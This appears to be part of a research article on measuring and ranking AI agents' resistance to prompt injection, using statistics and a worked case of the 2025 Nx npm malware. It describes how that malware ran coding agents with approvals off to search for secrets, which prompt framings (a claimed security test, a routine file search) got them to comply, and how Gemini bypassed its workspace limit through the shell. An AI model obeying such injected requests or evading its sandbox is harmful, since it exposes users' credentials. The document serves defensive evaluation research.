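If half the agents never comply and the other half comply 40% of the time, the average is still 20% per reading, but only about 50% of agents will have complied after ten readings. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes such variation with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities. With parameters 0.5 and 2, this distribution also averages 20%, but about 61% of agents would have complied after ten readings.

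Rankings can reverse as the number of tries increases. Feng and colleagues found that one attack method was less successful than another on the first try against GPT-4.1-mini but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. The same can happen with agents. Suppose every agent running A has a 5% chance of complying per reading, while one in ten agents running B always complies and the rest never do. B looks worse after one reading (10% against 5%) but much better after ten (10% against 40%). Researchers should therefore compare agents after the same number of readings and state that number.

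### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

For the model question, researchers also have to consider differences in setup that nobody recorded. They can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong an unknown confounder would have to be to explain the result, though they can't measure its actual effect.

Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, derive a limit for ratios of rates. Let *g* be how many times more common the hidden factor is among A's exposures than B's, and let *h* be the most by which it multiplies the risk of complying. On its own, the factor can produce a ratio between the agents of at most

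*gh* / (*g* + *h* − 1)

The E-value is the value *g* and *h* would both need to reach to explain away an observed ratio *R*. It equals *R* + √[*R*(*R* − 1)]. In the study of 200 attacks, *R* is 9%/5% = 1.8 and the E-value is 3.0. A hidden factor that is three times as common with A and triples the risk could account for the whole gap.

Confounders that strong are quite plausible for agents. In the earlier example where the safer model looked worse, shell access had *g* = 9 and *h* = 10, which is enough to produce a ratio of 5. If all of A's agents have a setting that none of B's have, *g* is unlimited and the setting only needs to multiply the risk by 1.8. This is usually the case when a researcher observes one setup of each agent.

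*Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends giving E-values for both the estimate and its confidence limit, and naming the confounders that might be responsible. In the example, the lower limit of the ratio is just above 1, and its E-value is only about 1.06. After the correction for templates, the interval includes 1, so chance alone could explain the gap.

Rosenbaum bounds apply the same idea to the paired test. The method, explained in *Sensitivity analysis for matched pair analysis of binary data* (Hasegawa and Small, 2017), in effect replaces the fair coin with a loaded one. The parameter Γ (gamma) is the greatest odds that hidden differences could give either outcome in a discordant pair. At Γ = 2, each discordant attack could have up to a two-thirds chance of being one that beat A, even if the models were equally resistant. The researcher then finds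 the largest Γ at which the result is still significant.

A one-sided test of the 12 to 4 split against a fair coin gives *p* = 0.038. The p-value reaches 0.05 at a Γ of about 1.07, so even a small hidden difference would overturn the result. Hasegawa and Small discuss a study of drivers who had been in a collision, in which 158 had been on a cellphone in the ten minutes before the crash but not at the same time on the previous comparable day, and 23 had been on one only at the earlier time. That result holds up to a Γ of 4.92.

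Some pairs of agents may have unlimited bias, for example when an attack asks for a key that B never had. Hasegawa and Small show that for yes-or-no outcomes, Γ can represent the average bias across pairs instead of the worst case, so the analysis can still be useful with a few such pairs.

### Selective reporting

Incidents are more likely to become public if they are striking or involve a closely watched product. If half of A's failures become public but only a tenth of B's, A will appear to fail five times as often as B, even if the two agents are equally resistant and equally exposed. Drug regulators face the same problem with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using such reports to work out how common a side effect is.

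Selection can also reverse a ranking. If a researcher hears only about the 18 of the 200 attacks that beat A, A's compliance rate is 100% and B's is 33%. If the researcher hears only about the ten that beat B, B's rate is 100% and A's is 60%. Hearing about every attack that beat at least one agent would be less harmful. Both rates would be far too high, but the data would still include the 12 attacks that beat only A and the 4 that beat only B, so the result of McNemar's test would not change.

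In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the selection of attacks affected both the success rates and the ranking of models. Across all attempts, success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was the least robust model by a wide margin. When the organisers reran 2,679 attacks that had each worked on at least one model, the rates rose to 2.5% for Opus and 45% for Gemini, but Qwen3 VL (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%) were now less robust than Gemini. The organisers had taken up to nine successful attacks for each model and scenario, so the set included more attacks that had worked on the models that were easier to break.

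Many of these attacks also failed when the organisers repeated them on the model where they first succeeded. An attack that becomes known because it worked once will often look weaker on a second try, even if nobody has fixed anything. Researchers can't fully correct for this selection afterwards, because they rarely know how many attacks went unreported. But they can list every attack they considered, including those that no agent followed, and calculate how uneven the reporting would have to be to produce the observed gap.

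### Results that would justify a ranking

The split of 12 to 4 would not justify ranking A below B. If the 200 attacks came from 200 separate templates, a split of 40 to 8, with ten further attacks that beat both agents, would be enough.

| | 12 against 4 | 40 against 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 20 | 200 |
| Compliance rates | 9% and 5% | 25% and 9% |
| Difference (95% interval) | 4 points (−3.5 to 11.5) | 16 points (9.6 to 22.4) |
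| Exact *p* | 0.08, ignoring templates | About 0.000003 |
| E-value (for the lower limit) | 3.0 (1) | 5.0 (2.9) |
| Largest Γ | 1.07, ignoring templates | 2.6 |

The stronger result would support ranking the two products, for attacks and users like those in the study, if the researcher knew which agents were exposed and had chosen the attacks without regard to which agents failed. Ranking the models would also require arguing that no unrecorded difference in setup could explain the gap. A Γ of 2.6 is respectable, but a single permission setting could have a larger effect than that.

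The weaker result doesn't show that the agents are equally resistant either, since its interval includes the possibility that A is 11 points worse. To call two agents equivalent, a researcher should decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter. If that is 2 points, the whole interval must lie between -2 and 2 points.

Comparing more agents requires stricter significance thresholds. Five agents make ten pairs, and even if all five were equally resistant, there would be a good chance that at least one pair differed at the 5% level. Holm's correction requires the smallest of the ten *p*-values to be below 0.005, the next below 0.0056, and so on. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies this correction to every pair, not just the interesting ones. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models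 on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims about their order hold up only when the analysis accounts for both the pairing and the number of comparisons.

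## A worked case: one malicious package and three coding agents

In August 2025, malware gave the same written request to three companies' coding agents on hundreds of developers' computers and recorded their replies. This is the closest known case of one attack reaching several deployed agents, but the request came from a program on the developer's own machine, not from a post or web page the agent was reading. The models are also more than a year old and the companies have since replaced them, so the results are a poor guide to the agents people use today.

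### How the malware used the agents

Nx is a popular tool for building JavaScript software. In the Nx team's account, Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the attack began when someone opened a pull request with shell commands in its title and one of the project's automated workflows ran them. This let the attacker steal the token that Nx used to publish on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. According to the timeline in Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware* (2025), the first malicious release appeared at 22:32 UTC on August 26, and npm removed the affected versions about four hours later.

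Each release ran a script as soon as someone installed it. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, reproduces the code, which worked in four steps.

1. The script quit on Windows. On macOS and Linux, it looked for Claude Code, Gemini CLI (Google's coding agent) and Amazon Q.
2. It ran every agent it found with the same prompt, always in that order and for at most 200 seconds each. All three products have an option that lets the agent act without asking for approval, and the script switched it on.
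3. The prompt asked the agent to write a list of files that might contain something valuable. The script saved the agent's reply and copied every file on the list.
4. If the script found a GitHub login, it uploaded everything to a new public repository in the victim's own account.

Many victims never chose to install the new version. Kurmi explains that the Nx extension for the VS Code editor ran the latest release of Nx just to check its version number.

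The uploads let researchers count refusals as well as successful attacks, because each one listed the agents that the script had found and what they had replied. Whether an upload happened depended on the GitHub login, not on the agent's answer, so one agent's failures were no more likely to become public than another's. Slower agents may be missing more often, though, because three agents could hold up an installation for ten minutes, and a developer who lost patience and cancelled it would have left no record.

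The script switched off approval requests in all three agents, which removed one of the usual confounds. This makes it easier to compare the models but harder to compare the products as people normally use them.

Each agent received the prompt as a direct command, with no sign that anyone but its user had sent it. A refusal therefore means that the model treated the request itself as harmful. This is weak evidence of resistance to indirect prompt injection, because an agent that refused to list wallet files might still obey a hidden instruction in a web page.

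### From an installed agent to a useful file

Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* has the most detailed published figures on the attack. More than 1,700 users had secrets leaked, and Wiz collected data on over a thousand of them. Wiz followed the attack through several stages, and many attempts failed at each stage.

| Stage | Claude Code | Gemini CLI | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed (share of victims) | About 46% | About 15% | About 5% |
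| Model refused | Almost a quarter | Less often than Claude | Similar to Claude |
| Workspace limits stopped the search | No figure | Almost a quarter | No figure |
| Useful file found | No figure | No figure | No figure |

Wiz doesn't give the share of victims who had Claude Code, but it can be calculated from the other numbers. About 50% of victims had at least one agent, 15% had at least two, and 1% had all three, which adds up to about 66 installations per 100 victims. Gemini and Q account for 20 of them, which leaves about 46 for Claude Code.

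Some agents failed before the model could comply or refuse. Common reasons were an account without credit, an invalid login, and a Claude Code installation whose owner had not yet accepted the option to skip permission prompts. If Wiz included these failed runs when it calculated the refusal rate, the rate among working installations was higher than a quarter.

The next two rows of the table separate the model's effect from the product's. Claude's models refused almost a quarter of the requests. Gemini's model refused fewer, but Gemini CLI confines the agent to its working folder by default, and this limit stopped almost a quarter of its runs.

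Many of the searches that did run found nothing of value. With all three agents, the search often covered only the folder that contained Nx and returned the same 14 or 15 harmless files. Wiz found fewer than 100 working secrets in more than 20,000 files leaked across 250 cases, so in most cases the agent probably didn't find a working password or key.

Wiz concludes that the AI step succeeded in under a quarter of cases but doesn't define a case. The 250 cases with leaked files would be just under a quarter of a sample slightly larger than 1,000. If the figure comes from these cases, it is a share of all victims, half of whom had no agent. Almost half of the victims with an agent would have lost files, so the figure would be much too low to use as a compliance rate.

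### Why GitGuardian's figures differ

GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches GitHub for leaked credentials, separately counted 366 systems on which the malware targeted an AI tool. On 95 of them (26%, 95% interval about 22% to 31%), the tool wrote the file that the prompt asked for. This rate is an average over three agents and several prompts.

It isn't clear how GitGuardian identified the 95. The script in Kurmi's post saved the contents of the listed files but not the list itself, so it would have recorded the same empty result whether the agent wrote no list or an empty one. The agents' replies can help tell the two cases apart, but they aren't always accurate. In a later test, Gemini created the file and then reported that it couldn't.

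Refusals by the AI tool probably explain only a minority of the failures on the other 271 systems, though GitGuardian suggests they explain many. If the tool had refused on a quarter of all 366 systems, that would account for about 90 failures. The other 180 or so would have had other causes, such as a missing login or a workspace limit.

The two firms also report different shares of victims who had an AI tool, about 50% for Wiz and 33% for GitGuardian. With roughly a thousand cases in each sample, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 percentage points. Neither firm has published its counting rules, so any explanation is a guess, but there are two obvious possibilities.

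- **What they counted.** Wiz gives a share of victims and GitGuardian a share of systems. A developer who ran the malware on a laptop with Claude Code and on a build server without it would be one victim with a tool, but two systems of which only one had a tool. This can't explain much of the gap if such repeats were rare. Wiz's 250 cases with leaked files involved 225 users, which suggests that they were.
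- **What counts as having a tool.** The script marked an agent as present if a command with the right name existed, whether or not it worked. Wiz's figure appears to include broken installations, since Wiz goes on to list what was wrong with them. If GitGuardian counted only agents that gave a proper reply, its share would be lower.

The second explanation seems more likely to account for most of the difference. It would also lower the success rate. The 95 systems are 26% of 366, but if half of GitGuardian's sample had a tool, as in Wiz's, they would be about 17% of the systems with a tool.

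### Four prompts in two hours

Every agent on a given machine received the same prompt, but the attacker changed the prompt between releases. McCarty (2025), in *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, examined 11 of the 19 malicious releases for the security company Safety and found four versions of the prompt. The attacker had published them all in just over two hours.

The first asked openly for files related to cryptocurrency wallets and private keys. The second claimed to be part of an authorised security test and asked for ordinary text and configuration files. The third dropped that claim and described the task as a routine file search. The fourth was similar but left out source code.

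A model that refuses to look for wallets may still list configuration files, so these are different tests. A compliance rate for "the Nx attack" averages all four, weighted by how many people installed each release. If each agent faced the same mix of releases, the comparison between agents could still be fair, but the result would hold only for that mix. The agents plausibly did face the same mix, because the time of installation determined the version, and Gemini users had no reason to install Nx at a different hour from Claude users.

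Sorting the published records by prompt would be better, but it is difficult. Wiz found only three versions of the prompt and matched each to a different ending in the names of the repositories that the malware created. Wiz assigns the security-test prompt to release 21.7.0, but McCarty found the third version in that release. If McCarty is right, the repositories with the ending that Wiz matched to the security-test prompt contain responses to two different prompts.

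### Safety's reruns

McCarty then ran each version through Claude and Gemini on one isolated Mac, with approvals switched off as in the attack. He did not test Amazon Q. The table gives the success rates from his summary, where success means the attacker would have got a useful list.

| Version | First release (UTC) | Request | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22:31 | Wallets and keys | 100% | 0% |
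| 2 | 23:54 | Claimed security test | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 00:17 | Routine file search | 0% | 20% |
| 4 | 00:37 | Narrower file search | 50% | 50% |

Claude looks far safer with the first version and far less safe with the second. Someone who had captured only one release would have reported a clear winner, but the winner would have depended on which release they captured.

Even the overall ranking could depend on how many victims installed each version. The newest release contained the first prompt for 82 minutes, the second for 23, the third for 20 and the fourth for 127, until npm removed it. If people had installed the newest release at a steady rate and McCarty's percentages had applied to them, the attack would have worked on Gemini about 62% of the time and on Claude about 36%. If half of the victims had instead received the second prompt, with the rest split evenly among the others,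 the figures would have been 50% for Gemini and 62% for Claude.

The percentages are very rough. For most combinations, McCarty reports only that he ran the prompt several times. The 20% comes from two successes in ten runs, which gives a 95% interval of about 3% to 56%. The figures for the fourth version also don't quite match his description of the tests. He describes two successes in five runs for Gemini, and he reports that Claude seemed to find 89 files every time.

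In several cases the attack failed even though the agent didn't refuse. McCarty started the agents in an empty folder, and with the third version they usually looked only there, found nothing and reported that they had finished. A victim's agent would often have started in a folder full of code, where the same search might have found a password. McCarty makes this point about Gemini and the second prompt. The sandbox therefore made the attack look less dangerous than it was for some victims.

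The records that victims' machines uploaded also conflict with the two most striking results in the table. Nichols examined five of these records in *NX Breach*. In one, Gemini refused the wallet prompt, which had worked every time in McCarty's tests. In another, Amazon Q, running a Claude Sonnet model, refused the security-test prompt because it couldn't verify that anyone had authorised the test. Claude had accepted that prompt on McCarty's machine. Wiz likewise found that mentioning penetration testing led to refusals.

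Amazon Q's own instructions may have made the model more cautious. Its reply described its role as helping with Amazon's cloud services and software development. The model versions may also have differed, since McCarty doesn't say which he used and published his results more than three weeks after the attack. With so few runs, the difference may also be due to chance. The 0% and 100% in the table should not be read as fixed properties of either model.

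### Which conclusions hold up

The best-supported finding about the products is that Gemini CLI's workspace limit still worked when the malware had switched off approvals. In McCarty's tests, the limit blocked Gemini's built-in file tools, but Gemini could sometimes get around it with a shell command. The published figures aren't enough to rank the three products, because neither Wiz nor GitGuardian gives a success rate for each one.

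The agents' behaviour mattered little to the victims, because the script collected GitHub and npm tokens without any help from AI. In the record in which Gemini refused, Nichols found that the script had still taken the owner's Gemini access key.

The Claude models probably refused this mix of prompts more often than the Gemini models did. Amazon Q ran Claude models in a different harness and had a similar refusal rate, which gives this some support. The support is limited because only about 5% of victims had Q and Wiz gives no exact rate. A higher refusal rate also doesn't necessarily mean greater resistance to this attack, let alone to injection in general. In McCarty's tests, Claude refused the crudest prompt every time but then listed 181,071 files for an attacker who claimed to have permission.

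Much of the variation came from the attacker's choice of words, accounts that had run out of credit, and the folder in which the agent happened to start, rather than from the models or products. These factors would differ in the next attack, even with the same agents.

A newer attack of the same kind can't be used to compare agents. According to grith's *AI Agent Backdoors Trivy Security Scanner, Weaponizes a VS Code Extension*, the hackerbot-claw account published two malicious versions of an editor extension in February 2026. Each version passed a single prompt to five coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini. grith, which sells security software for coding agents, reports no evidence that either version sent out any data. Without records of the replies, nobody can tell whether the agents refused, failed or never ran.

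The Nx records could still yield a better comparison than anyone has published. By Wiz's figures, only about 4% of victims had Gemini or Q without Claude, so most victims with Gemini also had Claude. In a sample of a thousand, that means at least 100 machines on which both agents received the same prompt from the same script, with the same owner and files. Researchers could apply McNemar's test to these pairs. They should compare refusals rather than lists of files, because both agents wrote to the same file and Gemini, which ran second, could overwrite what Claude had found. The main obstacle is that the records also contain victims' passwords and keys, so the firms that hold them can't simply publish them.

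## Running instrumented agents on live attacks: lessons from honeypots and antivirus tests

On machines that had both Claude Code and Gemini CLI, the Nx malware accidentally created something close to a fair comparison. Researchers can create one deliberately by setting up their own agents, identical except for the model, and sending them all to the same malicious page while the attack is live. They then know which agents read the text, which model each one ran and what it could do, and they are still testing an attack written by someone outside the study.

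Security researchers have tested browsers, antivirus products and phishing filters in similar ways for about twenty years. Much of what they learned applies to AI agents, but some of their methods rely on the software behaving the same way every time, and models don't.

### How a side-by-side test works

Suppose a researcher wants to compare models A and B on a page with a hidden instruction to send the user's access key to a certain address.

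1. The researcher builds one virtual machine with a harness, a set of tools and an invented user who has an inbox and a calendar. The researcher then copies the machine and connects half of the copies to A and half to B.
2. Each copy gets its own fake access key. Security researchers call such decoys honeytokens. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use one, so any use of a key identifies the copy that leaked it.
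3. All the copies receive the same ordinary task at the same moment, such as summarising the page. A few get a version of the page without the injection, to show what the agents do when nobody attacks them.
4. A proxy, a program through which all the traffic passes, records the page that each copy received and everything it tried to send. It diverts any message containing a fake key to an imitation of the attacker's server.
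5. The researcher deletes the copies and starts the next test from the original machine.

This removes the differences in owners, permissions, tools and dates that make public incidents hard to interpret. It can't remove the provider's filters, which run on the provider's computers, and the harness may still suit one model better than the other. To compare whole products instead, the researcher would run each model in its own harness with the default settings.

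### From server honeypots to client honeypots

A honeypot is a computer that its owner sets up to be attacked. Most honeypots are servers that wait for intruders, so their owners learn a lot about attackers but nothing about how victims differ. A client honeypot instead plays the victim by visiting suspicious sites. Yi-Min Wang, who led Microsoft's early work on client honeypots, said in CRN's *Microsoft's HoneyMonkeys Show Patching Windows Works* that with these "the client is the vulnerable one".

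*Automated Web Patrol with Strider HoneyMonkeys* (Wang, Beck and colleagues, 2006) describes a system in which a "monkey program" on a virtual machine opened a web address in Internet Explorer and waited about two minutes. The program clicked on nothing, so if a new program file appeared outside the browser's own folders, the site must have put it there without permission. The system then destroyed the virtual machine and started a clean one.

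In May and June 2005, the researchers used 20 computers to check 16,190 suspicious addresses and found 207 that could break into an unpatched Windows XP machine. Following the redirects from those pages raised the number to 752. They then compared machines with different levels of updates.

| Windows XP machine | Addresses that compromised it, out of 752 |
|---|---|
| Service Pack 1, unpatched | 688 |
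| Service Pack 2, unpatched | 204 |
| Service Pack 2, patched to early 2005 | 17 |
| Service Pack 2, fully patched | 0 |

The attackers and the sites were the same in every row, so the updates are the obvious explanation for the differences. The zero lasted only until early July, when the system found a site exploiting a flaw that had no patch. Within five days, 26 of the 752 addresses had switched to the new attack. An AI agent's perfect score could become outdated just as quickly.

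A client honeypot for AI agents would compare different models instead of patch levels, but two parts of the method would need to change. One is how it detects an attack. The monkey program never approved an installation, so any installation proved an attack. Agents are supposed to act, and one that opens a link on a malicious page may only be doing its job, so the researcher has to look for actions that the task could never require, such as sending out a fake key.

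The other problem is how to screen attacks. Wang and colleagues kept only addresses that could compromise an unpatched machine. This was reasonable because patches mostly remove weaknesses, although 64 of the 752 addresses compromised a machine with Service Pack 2 but failed against Service Pack 1. No AI model is the weakest against every attack, however, so keeping only pages that compromise model A would bias the comparison against A. It is better to select attacks by reading them.

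### Antivirus tests on live attacks

AV-Comparatives, an Austrian testing lab, regularly exposes competing antivirus products to the same live attacks. Its *Real-World Protection Test Methodology* describes a row of identical Windows machines, each with a different product. The lab updates every product, sends all the machines to one malicious address at once, waits several minutes and checks for changes to the system. It then resets the machines and moves on to the next address. The lab's *Factsheet Real-World Protection Test* (2026) covers 20 products and 200 live attacks in February and March.

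Several of the lab's rules would suit a test of agents.

- **Independent monitoring.** The lab's own software records what happened to the machine and doesn't rely on the product's account. Agents' accounts are no more reliable, as one of Gemini's replies in the Nx reruns showed.
- **A fixed answer to questions.** When a product asks the user what to do, the lab always chooses "Allow". If the machine then becomes infected, the lab scores the case as "user-dependent", separately from outright failures. An agent that asks its user whether to send the key also belongs in a category of its own.
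- **A test for false alarms.** The lab visits about a thousand popular domains and installs about a hundred ordinary applications to see whether the products block them. Without such a test, an agent that refused to read any page containing an instruction would get a perfect score. The equivalent for agents is a set of pages with instructions that the user does want followed, such as a recipe or a project's rules for contributors.

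Even 200 attacks can't separate products that perform almost equally well. Suppose one product blocks all 200 and another misses five, a gap of 2.5 percentage points. If two products were equally good and had five failures between them, all five would fall on the same product about 6% of the time. AV-Comparatives groups products with similar results into clusters and treats the members of each cluster as equally effective, unless they raise too many false alarms. Its *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026) summarises the longer test, in which seven of the 20 products shared the top award. Clusters would usually describe the evidence on AI agents better than a single winner would, though the agents' makers might prefer a single winner.

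In 2026 the lab also began to drop some attacks that every product had detected. It now tests slightly more than 100 cases a month and drops these attacks, oldest first, until 100 remain. This doesn't affect McNemar's test, but it lowers the scores a little. If the lab started with 220 cases and dropped 20, a product that missed four would score 98.0% instead of 98.2%.

Dropping the attacks that every agent resists could greatly inflate AI agents' measured compliance rates, because most public injections fail against almost every agent. Suppose 950 of 1,000 attacks fail against every agent and the researcher drops them. An agent that obeyed ten attacks would then have a compliance rate of 20% instead of 1%. The researcher therefore needs to keep the attacks that every agent resists when estimating how often an agent fails.

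### Random output and memory

An antivirus product will normally reach the same verdict if it scans the same file twice within a minute, but a model may respond differently to the same page. Suppose an attack works on agent A 20% of the time and on agent B 10% of the time. If the researcher runs each agent once, only A will fail in 18% of tests, only B will fail in 8%, and both will get the same result in the other 74%. With 20 copies of each agent, A will have more failures about 75% of the time, B will have more about 13% of the time, and the rest will be ties.

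Testers therefore need to run many copies of the agent at once when an attack may disappear within hours. The copies provide more information only about that attack, so they don't replace testing more attacks.

Resetting the machines keeps one test from affecting the next, but it also prevents the tests from catching delayed attacks that work through memory. A second set of copies could keep their memories for several weeks and read the same pages in the same order. Any difference that develops between A's copies and B's would then come from how the models responded to what they read, apart from chance and any changes the providers made during those weeks.

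A newly built agent may also be unusual because it has no stored history. To imitate an assistant that has worked for someone for six months, the researcher has to start each copy with the same six months of notes and messages. Writing these takes a lot of work, and one invented user can't represent everyone who owns an agent.

### Timing in phishing tests

How quickly defences improve can change how they rank. Phishing sites imitate banks and other trusted organisations to collect passwords, and browsers warn people about them partly by checking blocklists of known phishing addresses. In *An Empirical Analysis of Phishing Blacklists*, Sheng, Wardman and colleagues (2009) tested eight browser toolbars on 191 phishing sites less than 30 minutes old. Most of the blocklists caught fewer than 20% of the sites at first. Twelve hours later, the share of sites listed ranged from 47% to 83%.

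The lists grew at different speeds, so the best list in the first hour might not be the best that evening. Two tools that also used heuristics (rules for recognising a suspicious page) caught significantly more sites at the start. The early result probably matters more to users, because 63% of the phishing campaigns ended in less than two hours.

An AI agent is protected both by its provider's filters and by the model's own ability to recognise an attack. The provider may add a new attack to its filters within hours, much like adding an entry to a blocklist, but the model's ability changes only when the provider updates the model. A test in the first hour is therefore better evidence of the model's own resistance, while a test the next day also reflects how quickly the provider reacted. Researchers could run new copies of the agent on the same attack at set times, perhaps after one hour,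 twelve hours and a week, and report the results separately.

Testing the agents at different times would be much worse. AV-Comparatives' *Anti-Phishing Test Methodology* notes that phishing sites may vanish within hours, so all the machines browse to each one at the same moment. The lab tests every address as soon as it arrives and removes unsuitable ones afterwards. Attacks on agents last from minutes in Moltbook's list of new posts to a year or more on many web pages. On a forum, the test agents would have to be running before the attack appeared.

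Cranor, Egelman and colleagues (2006), in *Phinding Phish*, tested anti-phishing tools on web addresses from two sources and found that both the source and the freshness of the addresses could significantly change the results. A researcher comparing agents might similarly test them on one set of attacks from GitHub and another from ordinary web pages, then check whether the agents rank in the same order on both.

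Some questions require an attack that stays available longer than the original does. *PhishTime* (2020) describes a way to provide one. It looked for real phishing sites that blocklists had missed, copied important parts of their configuration, and used them in 2,862 harmless sites over nine months. Researchers could copy an injected page in the same way and send each new version of an agent to it, although rerunning the attack offline is often simpler.

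### Attackers who recognise a test machine

A malicious site can show a harmless page to visitors that look like researchers. Wang and colleagues expected this and listed three ways a site could recognise their machines. It could keep a list of their network addresses, ask a question that only a human visitor would answer, or look for signs of a virtual machine. They planned to use changing addresses from several large internet providers, so a site couldn't block the test machines without also turning away many real victims. They also developed a way to run the system on ordinary computers and compare the results with those from virtual machines.

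Oest, Safaei and colleagues (2019), in *PhishFarm*, measured how well such evasion works. They built 2,380 phishing sites on new domains and reported groups of them to ten anti-phishing organisations. Some sites were cloaked with filters taken from real phishing kits, which restrict who can see the phishing page, for example by admitting only mobile phones. Browsers blocked 49.4% of the sites without cloaking and 23.0% of the sites with it. Blocking took an average of 126 minutes for uncloaked sites and 238 minutes for cloaked ones.

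If a site hides an injection from every test agent, all of them will appear safe, and if it hides the injection from only one, that agent will appear more resistant than the others. A site can single out an agent by any detail that differs between them, such as a product name in the browser's description of itself. Running the models in the same harness removes most of these differences, although Lugoloobi and colleagues showed that an agent's actions can still reveal its model.

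The proxy's records show whether each copy received the same page. The researcher can also fetch the page from an ordinary home connection and compare it with the version the agents received. Harnesses can strip injections out before the page reaches the model, so the log of the model's input is a better record of exposure than the proxy's records.

The agents may recognise the test too. An inbox with only three messages, or an access key that has never given access to anything, could reveal that the situation is artificial. The model might then refuse an instruction it would otherwise have followed, or follow one because nothing appears to be at stake. Researchers can look for comments about a test in the agents' output, but a model may detect the test without commenting on it. If one model detects such tests more often than another, even a perfectly matched comparison will be biased.

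### Vendors who tune to the test

A product can also do well because its maker has seen the same attacks as the tester. Robert O'Callahan, a former Firefox engineer, suggested that F-Secure might have won a 2016 AV-Comparatives antivirus test only because it got its malware samples from the same sources as the lab (O'Callahan, 2017). He offered no evidence for this, but he couldn't find a statement of where the lab's samples came from. AV-Comparatives now states that it finds malicious addresses with its own crawler and by hand. On the rare days when these methods find too few, it uses addresses from outside researchers, who initially give them to no one else.

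AI developers also collect attacks, and a test based on attacks that Google found on the web might favour Gemini, even if nobody intended it to. Researchers can reduce this problem by using attacks that appeared after the models' release and collecting them independently of the developers. Having a second group repeat the comparison with its own attacks also helps. Antivirus buyers can already compare results from different testers, since the testing company SE Labs (2026) also gives every product the same threats, some of them live on the internet at the time of the test.

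A live test also reveals the attack to the providers being tested. The page passes through each provider's computers when its agent reads it, so any provider could add the attack to its filters the same day. Testing all the agents at the same time prevents one provider from learning from another's failure before its own agent is tested, but providers could still have blocked the attack by the time the test is repeated a month later.

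O'Callahan also complained that the products in the report he criticised had been tested on old software, Windows 7 and Firefox 43.0.4, when Windows 10 and Firefox 47.0.1 were available. The equivalent mistake with agents would be to test last year's harness because it is easier to install, and then apply the result to the one people use now.

### Instrumented machines for ordinary users

None of the tests so far includes a real user. In *A Clinical Study of Risk Factors Related to Malware Infections*, Lalonde Lévesque, Nsiempba and colleagues (2013) tried to fix this with a study modelled on a medical trial. They sold 50 people identical laptops at a reduced price and asked them to use the machines normally for four months. Every laptop had the same Trend Micro antivirus product and logging software. Participants brought their laptops in for monthly inspections, and those who attended every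 one got their money back.

The antivirus product detected 95 distinct threats on 19 of the 50 laptops. The inspections found another 18 that it had missed, on ten laptops, but 16 of these were adware or other unwanted programs rather than malware in the usual sense. The study included only one product, so the researchers couldn't compare it with a competitor, but they could count the laptops on which nothing had gone wrong. Public incidents usually lack this information.

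They also found that people with more computer expertise were more likely to encounter threats, but the sample included only about nine experts, seven of whom had at least one detection. Some of the same researchers later reported in *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks* (Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues, 2018) that expertise, heavy network use and file sharing were all associated with more attacks. If the same is true of agents, the most skilled owners may expose their agents to the most injections, and a model popular with those owners will have more public failures.

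Researchers could run a similar trial with agents by assigning each volunteer one of two models at random. This would remove the effect of people choosing their own model, which statistical adjustment cannot do with certainty. But volunteers' agents would rarely encounter an attack. Khodayari and Acharya found injections on about ten pages per million addresses. At that rate, 50 agents each reading 1,000 pages a day for four months would encounter about 60 pages with injections, or 30 per model. Distinguishing a 9% compliance rate from a 5% rate would take about 635 exposures per model.

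A company with access to millions of machines can overcome this shortage. At the Virus Bulletin conference in 2016, Lalonde Lévesque, Fernandez and colleagues presented a comparison of antivirus products based on data that Microsoft's security tools gathered from Windows computers. The ranking of the products changed with the users' age, gender and socio-economic status. AI developers hold comparable records, but each only for its own agents. An outside researcher can approximate the comparison by repeating the side-by-side test with several invented users, for example a programmer who grants every permission and a retired person who grants almost none.

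### Counting messages from inside a spam network

A side-by-side test measures how often the researcher's own agents obey an attack, but not how many other people's agents read it. *Spamalytics*, a 2008 study, solved the equivalent problem for spam. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues gained control of part of the Storm botnet, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its messages to point to harmless copies of the spammers' websites.

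Over 26 days, the observed computers sent about 350 million advertisements for an online pharmacy. Mail servers accepted about 83 million of them, 10,522 recipients visited the site, and 28 tried to buy something. Calculated from the website's records alone, the success rate would be about 0.3% (28 of 10,522), more than 30,000 times the rate per message sent.

The tracked links that Zenity posted on Moltbook record only visits, a step in the middle of this chain. The forum operator's feed log covers the earlier part. With that log, a researcher could roughly estimate how many agents obeyed an attack by multiplying the number of accounts that fetched it by the compliance rate in a side-by-side test. The estimate would assume that the test agents resembled the real ones and that each account was one agent. An outsider who tried to get the numbers from the attacker's own systems, as Kanich and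 colleagues did, would face serious ethical and legal questions.

### Honeypots built for AI agents

Most existing honeypots for AI agents treat the agent as the attacker. In 2024, Reworr and Volkov of Palisade Research put a deliberately vulnerable server on the internet and planted instructions in it that a language model would respond to but a human or a simple script would not. In about three months, the server recorded roughly eight million attempts to break in, and the researchers identified eight as possibly coming from AI agents.

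In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) defended web applications with known flaws by planting decoys in them. Once a visitor touched a decoy, a router sent all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. Claude Opus 4.8, playing the attacker, broke into 26 of 40 applications without this defence and 5 with it. ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies had used in real intrusions, broke into 20 of 40 without the defence and none with it, although only 31 of the 40 defended runs were valid.

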